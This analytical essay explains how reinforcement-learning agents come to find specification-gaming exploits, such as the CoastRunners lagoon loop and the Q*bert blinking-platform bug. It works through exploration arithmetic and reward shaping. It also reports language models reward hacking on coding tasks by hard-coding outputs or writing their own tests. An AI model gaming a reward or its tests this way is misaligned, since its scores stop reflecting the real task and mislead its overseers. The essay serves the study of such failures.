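# How exploration reached the classic specification-gaming exploits

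## What must happen before a learner can exploit a flaw in its score

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a task's stated objective in a way the designer did not intend. Many papers call much the same thing reward hacking. People do it too, as when a student copies homework answers and earns the mark without learning the material. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) make that comparison in *Specification gaming*. They had collected around 60 examples from artificial learning systems. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. In another, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a boat in the racing game CoastRunners circled a lagoon hitting targets and never finished the race.

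A flaw in a scoring rule has no effect on training until the learner's own behaviour triggers it. A learner that starts from random behaviour may take a very long time to do that, or may never do it. Accounts of these cases usually focus on the faulty rule rather than on how the learner reached the flaw.

### The basic terms, with an invented example

Most of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned them. For example, a simulated warehouse robot might take one of six actions at each time step: moving in one of four directions, lifting a parcel, or putting one down. The robot's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The policy is usually a neural network, whose adjustable numbers, called weights, determine how probable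 each action is in each situation. An episode is one complete run of the task, here 200 time steps, and the return is the total reward the robot collects in that episode. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course on reinforcement learning, explains that some methods count later rewards for less by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a designer wants a robot to load parcels onto a truck, so she puts a light beam across the loading door and gives the robot one point whenever a parcel breaks the beam. A robot that does the job well carries out 12 parcels in an episode, for a return of 12. But the beam registers parcels in both directions, so a robot that paces back and forth through the door holding one parcel gets a point at every step and could end the episode with more than 150. Pacing is an exploit, a behaviour that gains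 score from a flaw in the scoring rule, the game or the simulator.

### Discovery, payoff and retention

Before training can teach this robot to pace, the robot has to carry a parcel back through the beam at least once (discovery). That attempt then has to score above the robot's current average (payoff). Finally, the resulting update has to make the behaviour frequent enough that it happens again before other updates cancel the gain (retention).

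OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) makes a similar distinction between finding a sequence of actions that leads to reward and remembering it. Payoff is a separate requirement because a return matters only in comparison with what the policy already earns. Suppose the robot's first clumsy attempt at pacing scores 5 points. Training will encourage the attempt if the robot averages 2 points at that stage, but discourage it if the robot averages 12, even though a polished version would outscore every legitimate delivery run.

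Policy-gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, make the comparison explicit. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* describes their key idea as making actions more probable when a higher return follows them and less probable when a lower one does. The robot plays a batch of episodes, drawing each action at random from the probabilities its network assigns. For every action it took, the training program estimates the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the return expected after taking action a in situation s, and V is the return expected on average from that situation, under the current policy. The program then calculates which small change to each network weight would make that action more probable in that situation. It moves the weights in that direction in proportion to the advantage, or in the opposite direction if the advantage is negative.

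If the robot averages 12 and one episode with some accidental pacing brings 30, the update raises the probability of the actions that came before the extra points. The designer's intention affects this update only through the points. Useless actions become more likely along with useful ones, because a single return is not enough to distinguish the step through the beam from a pointless detour on the way to it. Over many episodes the effects of the detours tend to cancel out, because detours occur in poor episodes about as often as in good ones.

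How far an exploit's score stands out depends on the current average. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs of language models on programming problems with known loopholes. In one set-up, the model could write its own test function, which the training program would then run. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and a further 3 for passing either the real tests or the loophole check, and the algorithm judged each answer against the other answers to the same problem. In a group of 16 answers scored this way, a single exploit among 15 programs that compile but fail would be about 3.9 standard deviations above the group's mean. The same exploit would be only about half a standard deviation above the mean if the other answers were 12 correct programs and 3 failures.

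This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that the exploit came to dominate (at least half of all sampled answers) earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orderings. They suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, when correct answers are rare and compete only weakly with the exploit. They also found that how often the model used the exploit before training did not by itself determine when the exploit would take over. In their other set-up, where the model could see some example tests, clear cases of hard-coding the expected outputs were much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples, but hard-coding eventually prevailed.

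### Where new behaviour comes from

Discovery depends on exploration, the variation in behaviour through which a learner tries things it does not yet favour. The policy-gradient robot explores by action noise, picking each action partly at random. With parameter noise, the training program instead changes the policy's weights at random and plays whole episodes with the changed policy. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) describes a method that combines parameter noise with selection, testing many altered copies and moving the weights towards the alterations that scored best. In self-play, agents train against current or past versions of themselves. Each agent may still explore by action noise, but every improvement in its opponents also puts it in situations it has not met before.

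These differences affect which behaviours a learner is likely to find by chance. OpenAI's *Better exploration with parameter noise* (2017) points out that action noise varies behaviour from one moment to the next, whereas parameter noise keeps it consistent over time. Suppose an exploit requires the warehouse robot to go east ten times in a row. A robot that picks evenly among its six actions will almost never do that. A randomly altered network that outputs "east" whatever it observes will do it every time, and such networks may not be rare.

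Random actions can also work better than random network weights. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player climbs through chambers collecting keys and treasure, OpenAI found that a network with random weights was very unlikely to reach the first key, while random actions occasionally did. How hard an exploit is to find therefore depends on how the learner searches.

### The arithmetic of discovery

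Let p be the probability that an exploit occurs in a single episode, and suppose that p stays the same from one episode to the next. The first success then takes 1/p episodes on average, and the chance of at least one success in N episodes is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

An exploit that occurs once in a thousand episodes takes 1,000 episodes to find on average. The chance that a learner has seen it is about 10% after 100 episodes, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000.

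Even a rare exploit is likely to appear if a model produces enough answers. Deng and colleagues' runs produced more than 19.3 million answers, or about 59,000 per run. An exploit that a model produced once in 10,000 answers would be nearly certain to appear somewhere in such a run, even if training never raised its rate. They also varied the number of answers per problem between 16 and 64, and found that more answers could make the exploit take over sooner. The formula suggests why, since a larger group is more likely to contain the exploit. If each answer has a 1% chance of containing it, a group of 16 contains at least one example about 15% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47% of the time.

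Long, exact sequences are much harder to find by chance. Suppose an exploit takes ten exact actions in a row, with six choices at each step, and gives no reward until the tenth. A learner that chooses uniformly at random has a (1/6)^10, or 1 in 60,466,176, chance of getting it right on a given attempt. It would need about 42 million attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success.

Now suppose that each correct action earns its own reward, and that the learner retains each action it has found. It then learns the actions one at a time, taking six tries on average for each, or about 60 for the whole sequence. The exploit and the randomness are the same in both versions, but every partial success is now a stepping stone, an intermediate behaviour that earns reward itself and makes a later behaviour easier to reach.

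The same arithmetic applies to behaviour that designers want. To get the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb down a ladder, get down a rope, climb down another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder, and the probabilities of doing each by chance multiply. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, report that uniformly random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps. They also analyse a toy problem, a walk along a cliff in which one of two actions leads forward, the other leads over the edge, and the only reward is at the far end. With N positions, random search needs on the order of 2^N steps, or about a million for N = 20.

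To fix this, they started the agent just short of the reward, at a point taken from a human demonstration, and moved the starting point back as the agent succeeded. The paper gives the amount of exploration this requires as quadratic in N, while OpenAI's blog post on the same work gives it as linear; both grow far more slowly than 2^N. The two figures are consistent if the post's is for attempts and the paper's is for time steps, since each attempt may last up to N steps.

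The ten-action example treats an exploit as one exact sequence of equally likely choices. Real exploits usually have many near variants that also work, which raises p, and the probabilities of the choices are unequal and change during training. In the warehouse, an untrained robot that wanders and drops parcels will almost never carry one through the beam and back. But a robot that has learned to deliver stands at the door with a parcel 12 times per episode. If its policy still gives a 1% probability to stepping back each time, the exploit will begin in about 11% of episodes. Learning the intended task therefore makes the exploit much easier to find, because it repeatedly brings the robot to the place where the exploit can begin. This is one way to understand the warning by Krakovna and colleagues that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would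 miss.

Training can also make an exploit harder to discover. A policy-gradient learner typically becomes less random over time, as its updates favour rewards it has already found. According to OpenAI's guide, this may trap the learner in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. If the chance of stepping back falls from 1% to 0.01% before the robot has gained any reward from it, the exploit begins in roughly one episode in 800.

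### How a success can be lost

The figure of 60 tries also depends on the learner having perfect memory, which updating a neural network does not guarantee. Suppose again that an exploit occurs once in 1,000 episodes, that it turns up in a batch of 100, and that the update doubles its probability. The next batch still has only about an 18% chance of containing it. Every batch without the exploit also changes the same weights, and those changes may undo the gain.

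*Match or Replay*, a 2026 paper on self-imitation, attributes slow learning partly to agents' failure to build systematically on earlier successes. It gets better results on tasks with sparse rewards by replaying successful episodes. *Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) had already found that training an agent to reproduce its own good past experiences helps greatly on tasks that are hard to explore. OpenAI reported that some of its Montezuma's Revenge runs failed to converge even when they started from a demonstration. Success took careful tuning of how random the agent's actions were, because too much randomness spoiled long stretches of play and too little stopped the learning.

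One discovery can be enough for a learner that reliably remembers the exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested language models on runs of ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with an exploit involving the hidden solution and a memory that carried over between games. Models often needed several games before they first used the exploit, but almost always used it again afterward. They retained it through the stored memory, not through weight updates, so we can infer little from this result about how quickly a policy gradient would have made the exploit a habit.

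### The limited-exploration argument

According to the limited-exploration argument, learners seldom adopt extreme strategies, because training reinforces only behaviour they happen to try and no practical learner tries everything. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives a version of this argument. The well-known exploits in games and simulators are a test of it, since in each of them a search found behaviour that its designers had not foreseen. How much they weaken the argument depends on whether the search found that behaviour by a rare accident that a little less exploration would have prevented, or through a series of small, rewarded steps that almost any working learner would have taken.

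## How random actions led the CoastRunners boat to its loop

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei's short account of the CoastRunners boat, written for OpenAI in December 2016, is the original source for one of the most retold cases of specification gaming. Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, so it included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

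The trained boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored 20 percent more on average than human players, and more than any boat could score by completing the course normally.

### What the record leaves out

Clark and Amodei did not name the learning algorithm or report the training time, the number of runs or a learning curve. The only score they gave was a comparison with humans. It is therefore unclear whether the boat found the lagoon early or late in training, or whether other runs ended up somewhere else. Even the claim that the boat explored by random actions is inferred from the methods OpenAI was using at the time.

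Later accounts do not fill these gaps, and they disagree about where the points came from. Krakovna and colleagues describe them as a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides a learner towards a goal. Clark and Amodei describe them as the game's own score. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) does too, although it calls CoastRunners an Atari game and OpenAI's screenshot shows a browser game. Whether the points were a shaping reward or the game's score matters because a shaping reward normally adds to a reward for the real goal and, as far as the original account goes, the boat had no reward for finishing.

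OpenAI trained the boat on Universe, software that lets an agent use ordinary programs through screen pixels and a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), the launch announcement from the same month, suggests that the points came from the game itself. For browser games written in Flash, a neural network read the score off the screen, and the software passed it to the agent as reward. The announcement also describes the standard training method, in which an agent learned from random actions over tens of millions of trials. OpenAI had trained agents on several racing games with reinforcement learning.

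Some Universe agents started by imitating human players instead of acting randomly. Clark and Amodei suggest imitation as a remedy that would have made the CoastRunners boat finish the race, so the boat probably did not start that way.

OpenAI (2016) also published a starter agent for Universe. It uses A3C, a policy-gradient method in which several copies of the agent play at once and update a shared network. Each copy explores through action noise, and a small training bonus favors spreading probability across actions. Clark and Amodei's account doesn't connect the boat to this code, but the starter agent's results give an idea of how much play a racing game needed. On Neon Race, 16 copies reached 80% of the maximum score in one to two hours and the full score in about 12. At the default five actions per second, 12 hours comes to about 3.5 million actions across all the copies.

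Universe also limited how fast an agent could gather experience. Its games could only run in real time, according to OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), which announced a competition on a successor platform. One copy of a game could therefore supply at most 24 hours of play a day, or 432,000 actions at five per second. OpenAI ran 32 copies at once for another Universe game. If the boat had trained on 32 copies for a full week, it would have taken about 97 million actions. The true figure could be higher or lower, but the boat very likely found its loop with far less play than the billions of steps a fast simulator can provide.

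### Why random actions could be enough

The following account is also an inference. A boat that presses keys at random will drift along the first part of the course, where it will probably hit a target now and then. It gets the points immediately, so a policy-gradient update makes the last few steering actions more likely. As the boat gets better at reaching targets, it covers more water and eventually enters the lagoon. The difficulty of that step depends on how far the lagoon is from the start, which Clark and Amodei did not say.

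Inside the lagoon, the boat scores points even when it hits only some of the targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clumsy boat has a 30% chance of hitting each of the three targets on every circuit. It will hit at least one target on 66% of circuits and average 0.9 targets per circuit. Slightly better steering that raises each chance to 40% brings the average to 1.2, and a boat that hits 95% of the targets averages 2.85. The timing can also improve gradually. A boat that comes round before a target has reappeared can score more by turning slightly wider. Because each small improvement raises the score, the boat can learn the perfect circuit in steps, without first completing it by chance.

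The same updates make the boat less likely to leave the lagoon. As circling scores more points, the learner's estimate of the return from the lagoon rises. Steering out towards the finish line then counts as worse than average, and becomes rarer, unless the rest of the course yields even more. A boat that rarely leaves has few chances to get better at racing.

Whether circling beats racing depends on the time limit and on how heavily the learner discounts later rewards. In an example with invented scores, each target is worth 100 points and finishing earns a bonus of 3,000, though CoastRunners as Clark and Amodei describe it has no such bonus. A racing boat hits 20 targets, one every four seconds, and finishes after 80 seconds with 5,000 points. A circling boat hits two targets in the first eight seconds, reaches the lagoon after ten, and then hits a target every two seconds until time runs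 out. The table compares their returns, using the starter agent's settings of five actions per second and a discount factor of 0.99 per action.

| | Racing boat | Circling boat, 100-second limit | Circling boat, 120-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total points | 5,000 | 4,700 | 5,700 |
| Discounted return from the start | 495 | 715 | 719 |

Without discounting, circling earns more points than racing only if the time limit is longer than 106 seconds. With discounting, circling is worth more under both limits. The finishing bonus is 400 actions away, so its 3,000 points are worth only 54 at the start of the race. Under the 100-second limit, a learner with these settings would prefer to circle even though racing earns the higher score. The bonus would have to exceed 15,000 points for the learner to prefer racing.

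### A smaller boat race

Parts of this explanation can be checked against better-documented loops. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a miniature version of CoastRunners. The track is a ring of eight squares around a wall, and four of the squares have clockwise arrows. The agent loses 1 point for every move and gains 3 for entering an arrow square in the direction of its arrow. A separate score, which the agent never receives, measures net clockwise travel.

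A lap takes eight moves and earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. Stepping onto an arrow square and back again takes two moves and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point. Both strategies earn half a point per move, or 50 points over a 100-move episode. Discounting doesn't favor either strategy in the layout that *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reproduces, because the boat starts in a corner next to an arrow square and both strategies collect their 3 points on moves 1, 3, 5 and so on.

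Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on this task, and both learned to step back and forth instead of sailing round. A2C is a close relative of A3C and explores in the same way. Rainbow estimates how much each action is worth and usually takes the best one, but it explored by sometimes moving at random. The probability of a random move fell from 100% to 1% over the first 900,000 moves.

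The researchers ran each algorithm 20 times, for 1 million moves (10,000 full episodes) per run. They dropped the worst-performing quarter of the runs and averaged the other 15, so their results don't show in how many runs the boat moved back and forth. They also had to tune both algorithms a good deal before either maximised the visible reward well.

Dithering brings the same reward as driving laps, so reward alone cannot explain why the learners settled on it. They probably did so because dithering is easier to find. A boat that picks among four directions at random will start by moving onto the arrow, back, and onto the arrow again in one episode out of 64, or about 156 times in 10,000 episodes. It will start with a straight lap in one episode out of 65,536. The boat can learn a lap piece by piece, because every arrow gives a reward, but it has to learn the right move on eight squares,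 while dithering takes only two. Leike and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the way these learners explored helped to produce the exploit, since a learner that tried everything would have had no reason to prefer dithering.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

A similar loop appeared almost twenty years before CoastRunners. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They used Sarsa(λ), an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from the reward and the next action that follow it, and passes some of the credit back to earlier actions. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account of their first experiments, which rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for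 riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it collected reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

These circles took much more skill than two moves on a grid. In Randløv's follow-up study of the balancing task, *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent had nine combinations of turning the handlebars and shifting its weight. To succeed, it had to stay upright for 1,000 seconds, during which it covered 2.8 kilometres. At that speed, one circle would take between 45 and 112 seconds of continuous balancing. Random actions alone would almost never keep the agent upright that long.

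But the agent was learning to balance anyway, and a rider who can stay upright but isn't steering towards anything will often ride in curves. Any curve that heads towards the goal for part of the way earns some reward. Learning to balance, the intended skill, probably helped the agent find the exploit, much as learning to hit targets may have led the boat to its lagoon.

### Which rewards create loops

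Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the agent is to the goal. The extra reward for going from s to the next situation s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor.

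Without discounting (γ = 1), the extra rewards along any path add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, so a path that returns to its starting point gains nothing from them. With discounting, the total after n steps is γ^n Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_0). If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows. The extra rewards therefore change every policy's value by the same amount, −Φ(s_0), and the best policy stays the best.

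Klassen illustrates this with a simplified bicycle example. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1. Moving forward and then back therefore earns 1 point, and an agent that repeats this for long enough will outscore one that goes to the goal. The potential-based version also subtracts 3 points for every move back, so moving forward and back now totals 2 − 4 = −2, the same as with no extra rewards.

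Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any added reward without the potential-based form may change the best policy unless the designer can assume more about the task. They traced several known failures of shaping to such rewards, and Leike and colleagues explain the failure in their boat race the same way.

The theorem would not have been enough to fix either boat's behaviour, because potential-based rewards preserve whatever the original reward favours. Without the 3-point rewards, the gridworld boat loses 1 point per move whatever it does, so the original reward gives it no reason to complete laps. In CoastRunners, too, the target score seems to have been the whole reward. Both designers would have had to reward the real goal directly. One way to do this is with the gridworld's hidden score, which, as *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*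 (2026) describes it, rewards clockwise moves and penalises counter-clockwise ones, so moving back and forth leaves it at zero.

Potential-based rewards can still affect exploration. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, they have the same effect on learning as starting the learner with suitable value estimates. They can draw a learner towards promising places early on without letting it collect points there endlessly. But according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping rewards that lack the theorem's guarantee.

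### An exploit that gives no partial reward

OpenAI's Retro Contest announcement includes a different kind of exploit. The contest used levels from the Sonic the Hedgehog games, with about 18 hours of play (1 million time steps) on each test level. One policy discovered how to slip through the walls of a level, which let it keep moving right and score more. OpenAI had trained it with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The announcement does not give how many runs found this flaw or how long they took.

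Here the flaw was in how the game handled walls, and the benefit came from getting past an obstacle once rather than from repeating a small reward. A character that nearly slips through a wall presumably earns no more than one that bumps into it, so training has nothing to improve on until the first success. The ordinary reward for moving right probably helped. A policy that has learned to run right will press against walls many times with slightly different timing, and each contact is another chance to hit the flaw.

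Less exploration would probably affect the two kinds of exploit differently. If one wall contact in 2,000 lets the character through, the chance of at least one success is 92% after 5,000 contacts but only 22% after 500. If the gridworld boat also had a tenth of its experience, 1,000 random episodes instead of 10,000, it would still begin about 16 episodes with the dithering sequence, and it would get some reward for even a single step onto an arrow.

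## How random changes to network weights found the Q*bert bug

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) found an exploit in the Atari game Q*bert by randomly varying the weights of the policy network, rather than individual actions, as the Sonic policy that slipped through walls had done. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, dodges enemies, and completes a level by changing the colour of every platform. One policy completed the first level in a way that kept the game from advancing to the second. The platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million points.

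Chrabaszcz and colleagues used a canonical evolution strategy, a simple algorithm from the 1970s. They wanted to know whether it could match the more elaborate evolution strategy that OpenAI had published in 2017, and they came across the bug while comparing the two on eight Atari games.

### The algorithm, line by line

The policy network has about 1.7 million weights. It receives the last four processed screens, each reduced to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels, and outputs a number for every joystick action. The policy always takes the action with the highest number and repeats it for four frames.

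The training program first draws every weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. It then repeats four steps, where θ_t stands for the full list of weights in round t:

1. Create 798 variants of the network. For variant i, draw a list ε_i of 1.7 million random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and set the variant's weights to θ_t + σε_i.
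2. Play one episode with each variant and record its score.
3. Sort the variants by score and discard all but the best 50.
4. Average the noise of those 50, giving higher places a larger share, and add the result to the current weights:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + σ(w_1 ε_1 + w_2 ε_2 + … + w_50 ε_50).

In the last step ε_1 is the noise of the best variant, ε_2 that of the runner-up, and so on. The share of the variant in place j is

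w_j = (ln 50.5 − ln j) / S,

where S is the sum of ln 50.5 − ln k over all 50 places, so that the shares add up to 1. The best variant gets 8.2%, the tenth 3.4% and the fiftieth 0.02%. Only the order of the scores matters. A variant that wins its round by 900,000 points gets the same 8.2% as one that wins by 25.

The step size σ was 0.01. This figure comes from *An Evolution Strategy with Progressive Episode Lengths for Playing Games*, in which Fuks, Awad and colleagues at the same university later reused the settings. Each variant therefore shifts a typical weight by about a fifth of the initial spread. Chrabaszcz and colleagues first let the program adapt σ during training. They dropped this because a run had time for at most a few thousand rounds, too few to change σ noticeably in a network of this size.

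Nearly all the exploration came from parameter noise, because nothing in these steps makes the policy try a random action. Each episode does begin with a random number of do-nothing actions, up to 30, but in Q*bert this delay usually made no difference. Chrabaszcz and colleagues evaluated 12 Q*bert policies 30 times each, and nine of them got the same score every time. Most variants therefore probably played one fixed route through the game, and a round tried up to 798 routes.

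For that to work, a small change in the weights has to change what the policy does. OpenAI had introduced virtual batch normalization partly for this purpose, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues adopted it. The network rescales its internal signals by comparison with 128 screens collected from random play before training. This makes its choice of action more sensitive to noise in the weights.

### How OpenAI's version differs

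OpenAI's evolution strategy creates variants in the same way but learns from all of them. It uses each list of noise twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted. It then converts the scores into ranks r_i between 0 and 1 and estimates a gradient, the direction in which the score should improve fastest:

g = (1/(σλ)) × (r_1 ε_1 + r_2 ε_2 + … + r_λ ε_λ),

where λ is the number of variants. If adding some noise earns a rank of 0.9 and subtracting it earns 0.3, that pair pushes the weights along the noise with a strength of 0.6. A standard optimizer turns g into a step, and a further rule, called weight decay, pulls all the weights slightly towards zero. Chrabaszcz and colleagues point out that this is the calculation of REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, with the randomness in the weights.

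A few exceptional episodes may have more influence in the canonical method than in OpenAI's. Among 798 variants, OpenAI's method gives the best one a rank of almost 1 and the hundredth-best a rank of about 0.87, so the two have nearly equal influence. The canonical method ignores the hundredth-best and gives the best variant 2.4 times as much influence as the tenth-best.

### Two exploits

In one exploit, the policy gathers some points, then waits for an enemy to come close instead of completing the level. When the enemy is near, the policy jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, the policy gets the points for killing it, and the cycle repeats.

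The published accounts differ on whether the player loses a life by jumping. In the February 2018 preprint, Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the player loses a life but earns enough points from the kill to gain an extra one. In the conference version, they called the behaviour a known bug and wrote that the game does not count the jump as a lost life. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, also reports that no life is lost. Chrabaszcz and Hutter are among its many co-authors, so it does not independently confirm the conference version, but the two later accounts are probably a correction. If the preprint was right, the policy was exploiting the game's ordinary rule for extra lives, not a programming error.

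The blinking-platform exploit was new. After the policy completes the first level in a particular sequence, the game stays on that level. The policy hops about with no visible purpose and keeps gaining points until the episode ends. Chrabaszcz and colleagues capped episodes at 25,000 decisions, or 100,000 frames, which is about 28 minutes of play. A score near 960,000 therefore averages about 38 points per decision. The on-screen counter resets to zero after 99,999, so it must have rolled over about nine times.

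Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why the game behaves this way. The bug has since appeared on an original Atari console, so the flaw is in the game, not in the emulator. According to Lehman and colleagues, even Q*bert's original developers, who had made a different version, did not know about it.

### Runs, scores and reliability

Each training run used 400 CPUs for 10 hours. In each round, one CPU tested the current policy while the other 399 ran two variants each, for a total of 798 variants. Chrabaszcz and colleagues label these runs "5 hours" because 800 CPUs would have needed about that long. They also saved an early snapshot, labelled "1 hour", after two hours of actual training or 1 billion frames, whichever came first. They do not give the total number of frames or rounds for Q*bert.

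They made three runs with each method, using their own implementation of OpenAI's. The table gives each policy's mean score over 30 evaluations.

| Method | Early snapshot | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical evolution strategy | 8,000; 6,625; 5,850 | 263,242; 16,673; 5,137 |
| OpenAI's evolution strategy | 8,275; 1,400; 1,250 | 12,775; 5,075; 4,300 |

The scores are listed in descending order, so the run that ended at 263,242 may not have had the best early score. At least one canonical run got worse, since its final mean of 5,137 is below all three early scores. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not say which run learned to lure enemies off the pyramid, or how much that exploit scored.

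The mean of 263,242 comes from a few very high scores. In the preprint, the policy that found the blinking bug scored poorly in 22 of 30 evaluations, although its weights were the same each time and only the start of the game varied. The instructions in liorfuks's *meta_pop*, a code repository for the method, likewise report that the bug appeared in 8 of 30 evaluations. Thirty scores with that mean add up to 7,897,260. Eight scores of 960,000 would account for 7,680,000 of that, leaving about 9,900 for each of the other 22. Eight scores of 969,000 and 22 of 6,500 would fit the mean equally well and also reproduce the reported standard deviation of 433,050.

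In a typical evaluation, then, this policy probably scored less than the 12,775 that the best policy from OpenAI's method scored every time. Other policies were brittle too. The best canonical run on Breakout, a game of knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball, averaged 106 points, with a standard deviation of 158. Fuks and colleagues write that a policy trained this way can score well at Pong and still miss easy balls.

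The canonical method found the bug in one of three runs, which is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 91%. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also tried keeping the best 10, 20, 100, 200 or 400 variants instead of 50, with three runs for each number. They plot the scores but do not say how many of these runs found the bug.

### How a rare success could survive the averaging

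The search probably reached the blinking bug by first finding policies that complete the first level. Completing the level earns points, so the search would favour these policies even if the bug did not exist. Each variant of such a policy may take a slightly different route, and so has a chance of completing the level in the sequence that triggers the bug. Coming close to that sequence presumably earns no more than completing the level in any other way.

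If a run plays 798,000 episodes and has a one-in-three chance of finding the bug, the formula for repeated attempts gives a chance of about one in 2 million per episode. This estimate is based on only three runs, so the true figure could be anything from about one in 300,000 to one in 100 million. The estimate also counts only the successes that training kept, and the bug may have appeared more often and been lost.

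The algorithm can easily lose a success because it keeps an average of the variants and discards the successful one. If only one variant in a round triggers the bug, it ranks first and supplies 8.2% of the update. The new policy therefore moves only about 8% of the way towards that variant, while the other 49 shift it in unrelated directions. The algorithm will lose the exploit unless policies between the old weights and the successful variant can also trigger the bug.

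Once a few variants succeed in the same round, the averaging favours the exploit. Ten successful variants out of 798 would rank first and supply 51% of the update, and 40 would supply 98%. If their random changes have something in common, the next round will probably contain more successes. The exploit can therefore spread quickly even if the central policy still fails most of the time.

The same rule may help explain why the final policy was so unreliable, though Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not test this explanation. Reliable variants succeed more often, but each variant plays only one episode per round, so the algorithm can't distinguish one that triggers the bug every time from one that had a lucky start. When more than 50 variants succeed, they fill all the places that count, and their order depends on how many points each collected after the platforms began to blink.

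### Which parts of the set-up mattered

The experiment best isolates the effect of training time, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues evaluated the same runs at two points. None of the three early policies triggered the bug in any of its 30 evaluations, but one of the final policies did. That run therefore needed the extra hours to produce a policy that triggered the bug, though a variant may have triggered it earlier. The other two runs trained for the same extra hours, and their final policies did not trigger it.

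The comparison with OpenAI's method is much weaker evidence about selection. If both methods were equally likely to find the bug, a single success in six runs would still come from the canonical method half the time. The methods also differ in other ways, including paired noise, the optimizer and weight decay. Changing the number of variants kept is a cleaner test of selection, but detecting a difference in how often such a rare event occurs would take many more than three runs per setting.

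The experiment doesn't show whether parameter noise was necessary, because both methods rely on it. A fair test would train an agent with action noise for the same number of frames, under the same rules for rewards and episodes.

Those rules differed from the ones many Atari researchers use. One common practice is reward clipping, in which the training program replaces any reward above 1 with 1 and any below −1 with −1. Clipping keeps updates similar in size across games, but it changes what the agent learns to pursue. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a ghost earns at least 100 points and eating a pellet earns 25. After clipping, both are worth 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the agent in effect maximizes how often it is rewarded instead of how much.

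Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) reported in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that their agent learned to avoid strikes in Bowling and knock the pins down one by one. It did this because ten strikes in a row bring a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards, and they credit this for some of the strategies they saw. In Space Invaders, the best policy hit the high-scoring mothership every time it appeared. In Alien, the policy picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where new enemies appear and killed them for points.

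They did not train Q*bert policies with clipped rewards for comparison. Clipping would probably make luring less attractive, since a kill would count no more than any other scoring move. Clipping would probably do less to hide the blinking bug, because the bug keeps producing rewards for the rest of the episode.

Another common practice is to end each training episode when the player first loses a life. Toromanoff and colleagues note that several well-known agents learned this way. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let episodes continue through all the player's lives, to allow strategies that span several lives. This choice made luring possible only if the game counts the jump as a lost life, which is disputed. If it does, ending the episode there would rule out the whole cycle; otherwise, the cycle could continue under either rule.

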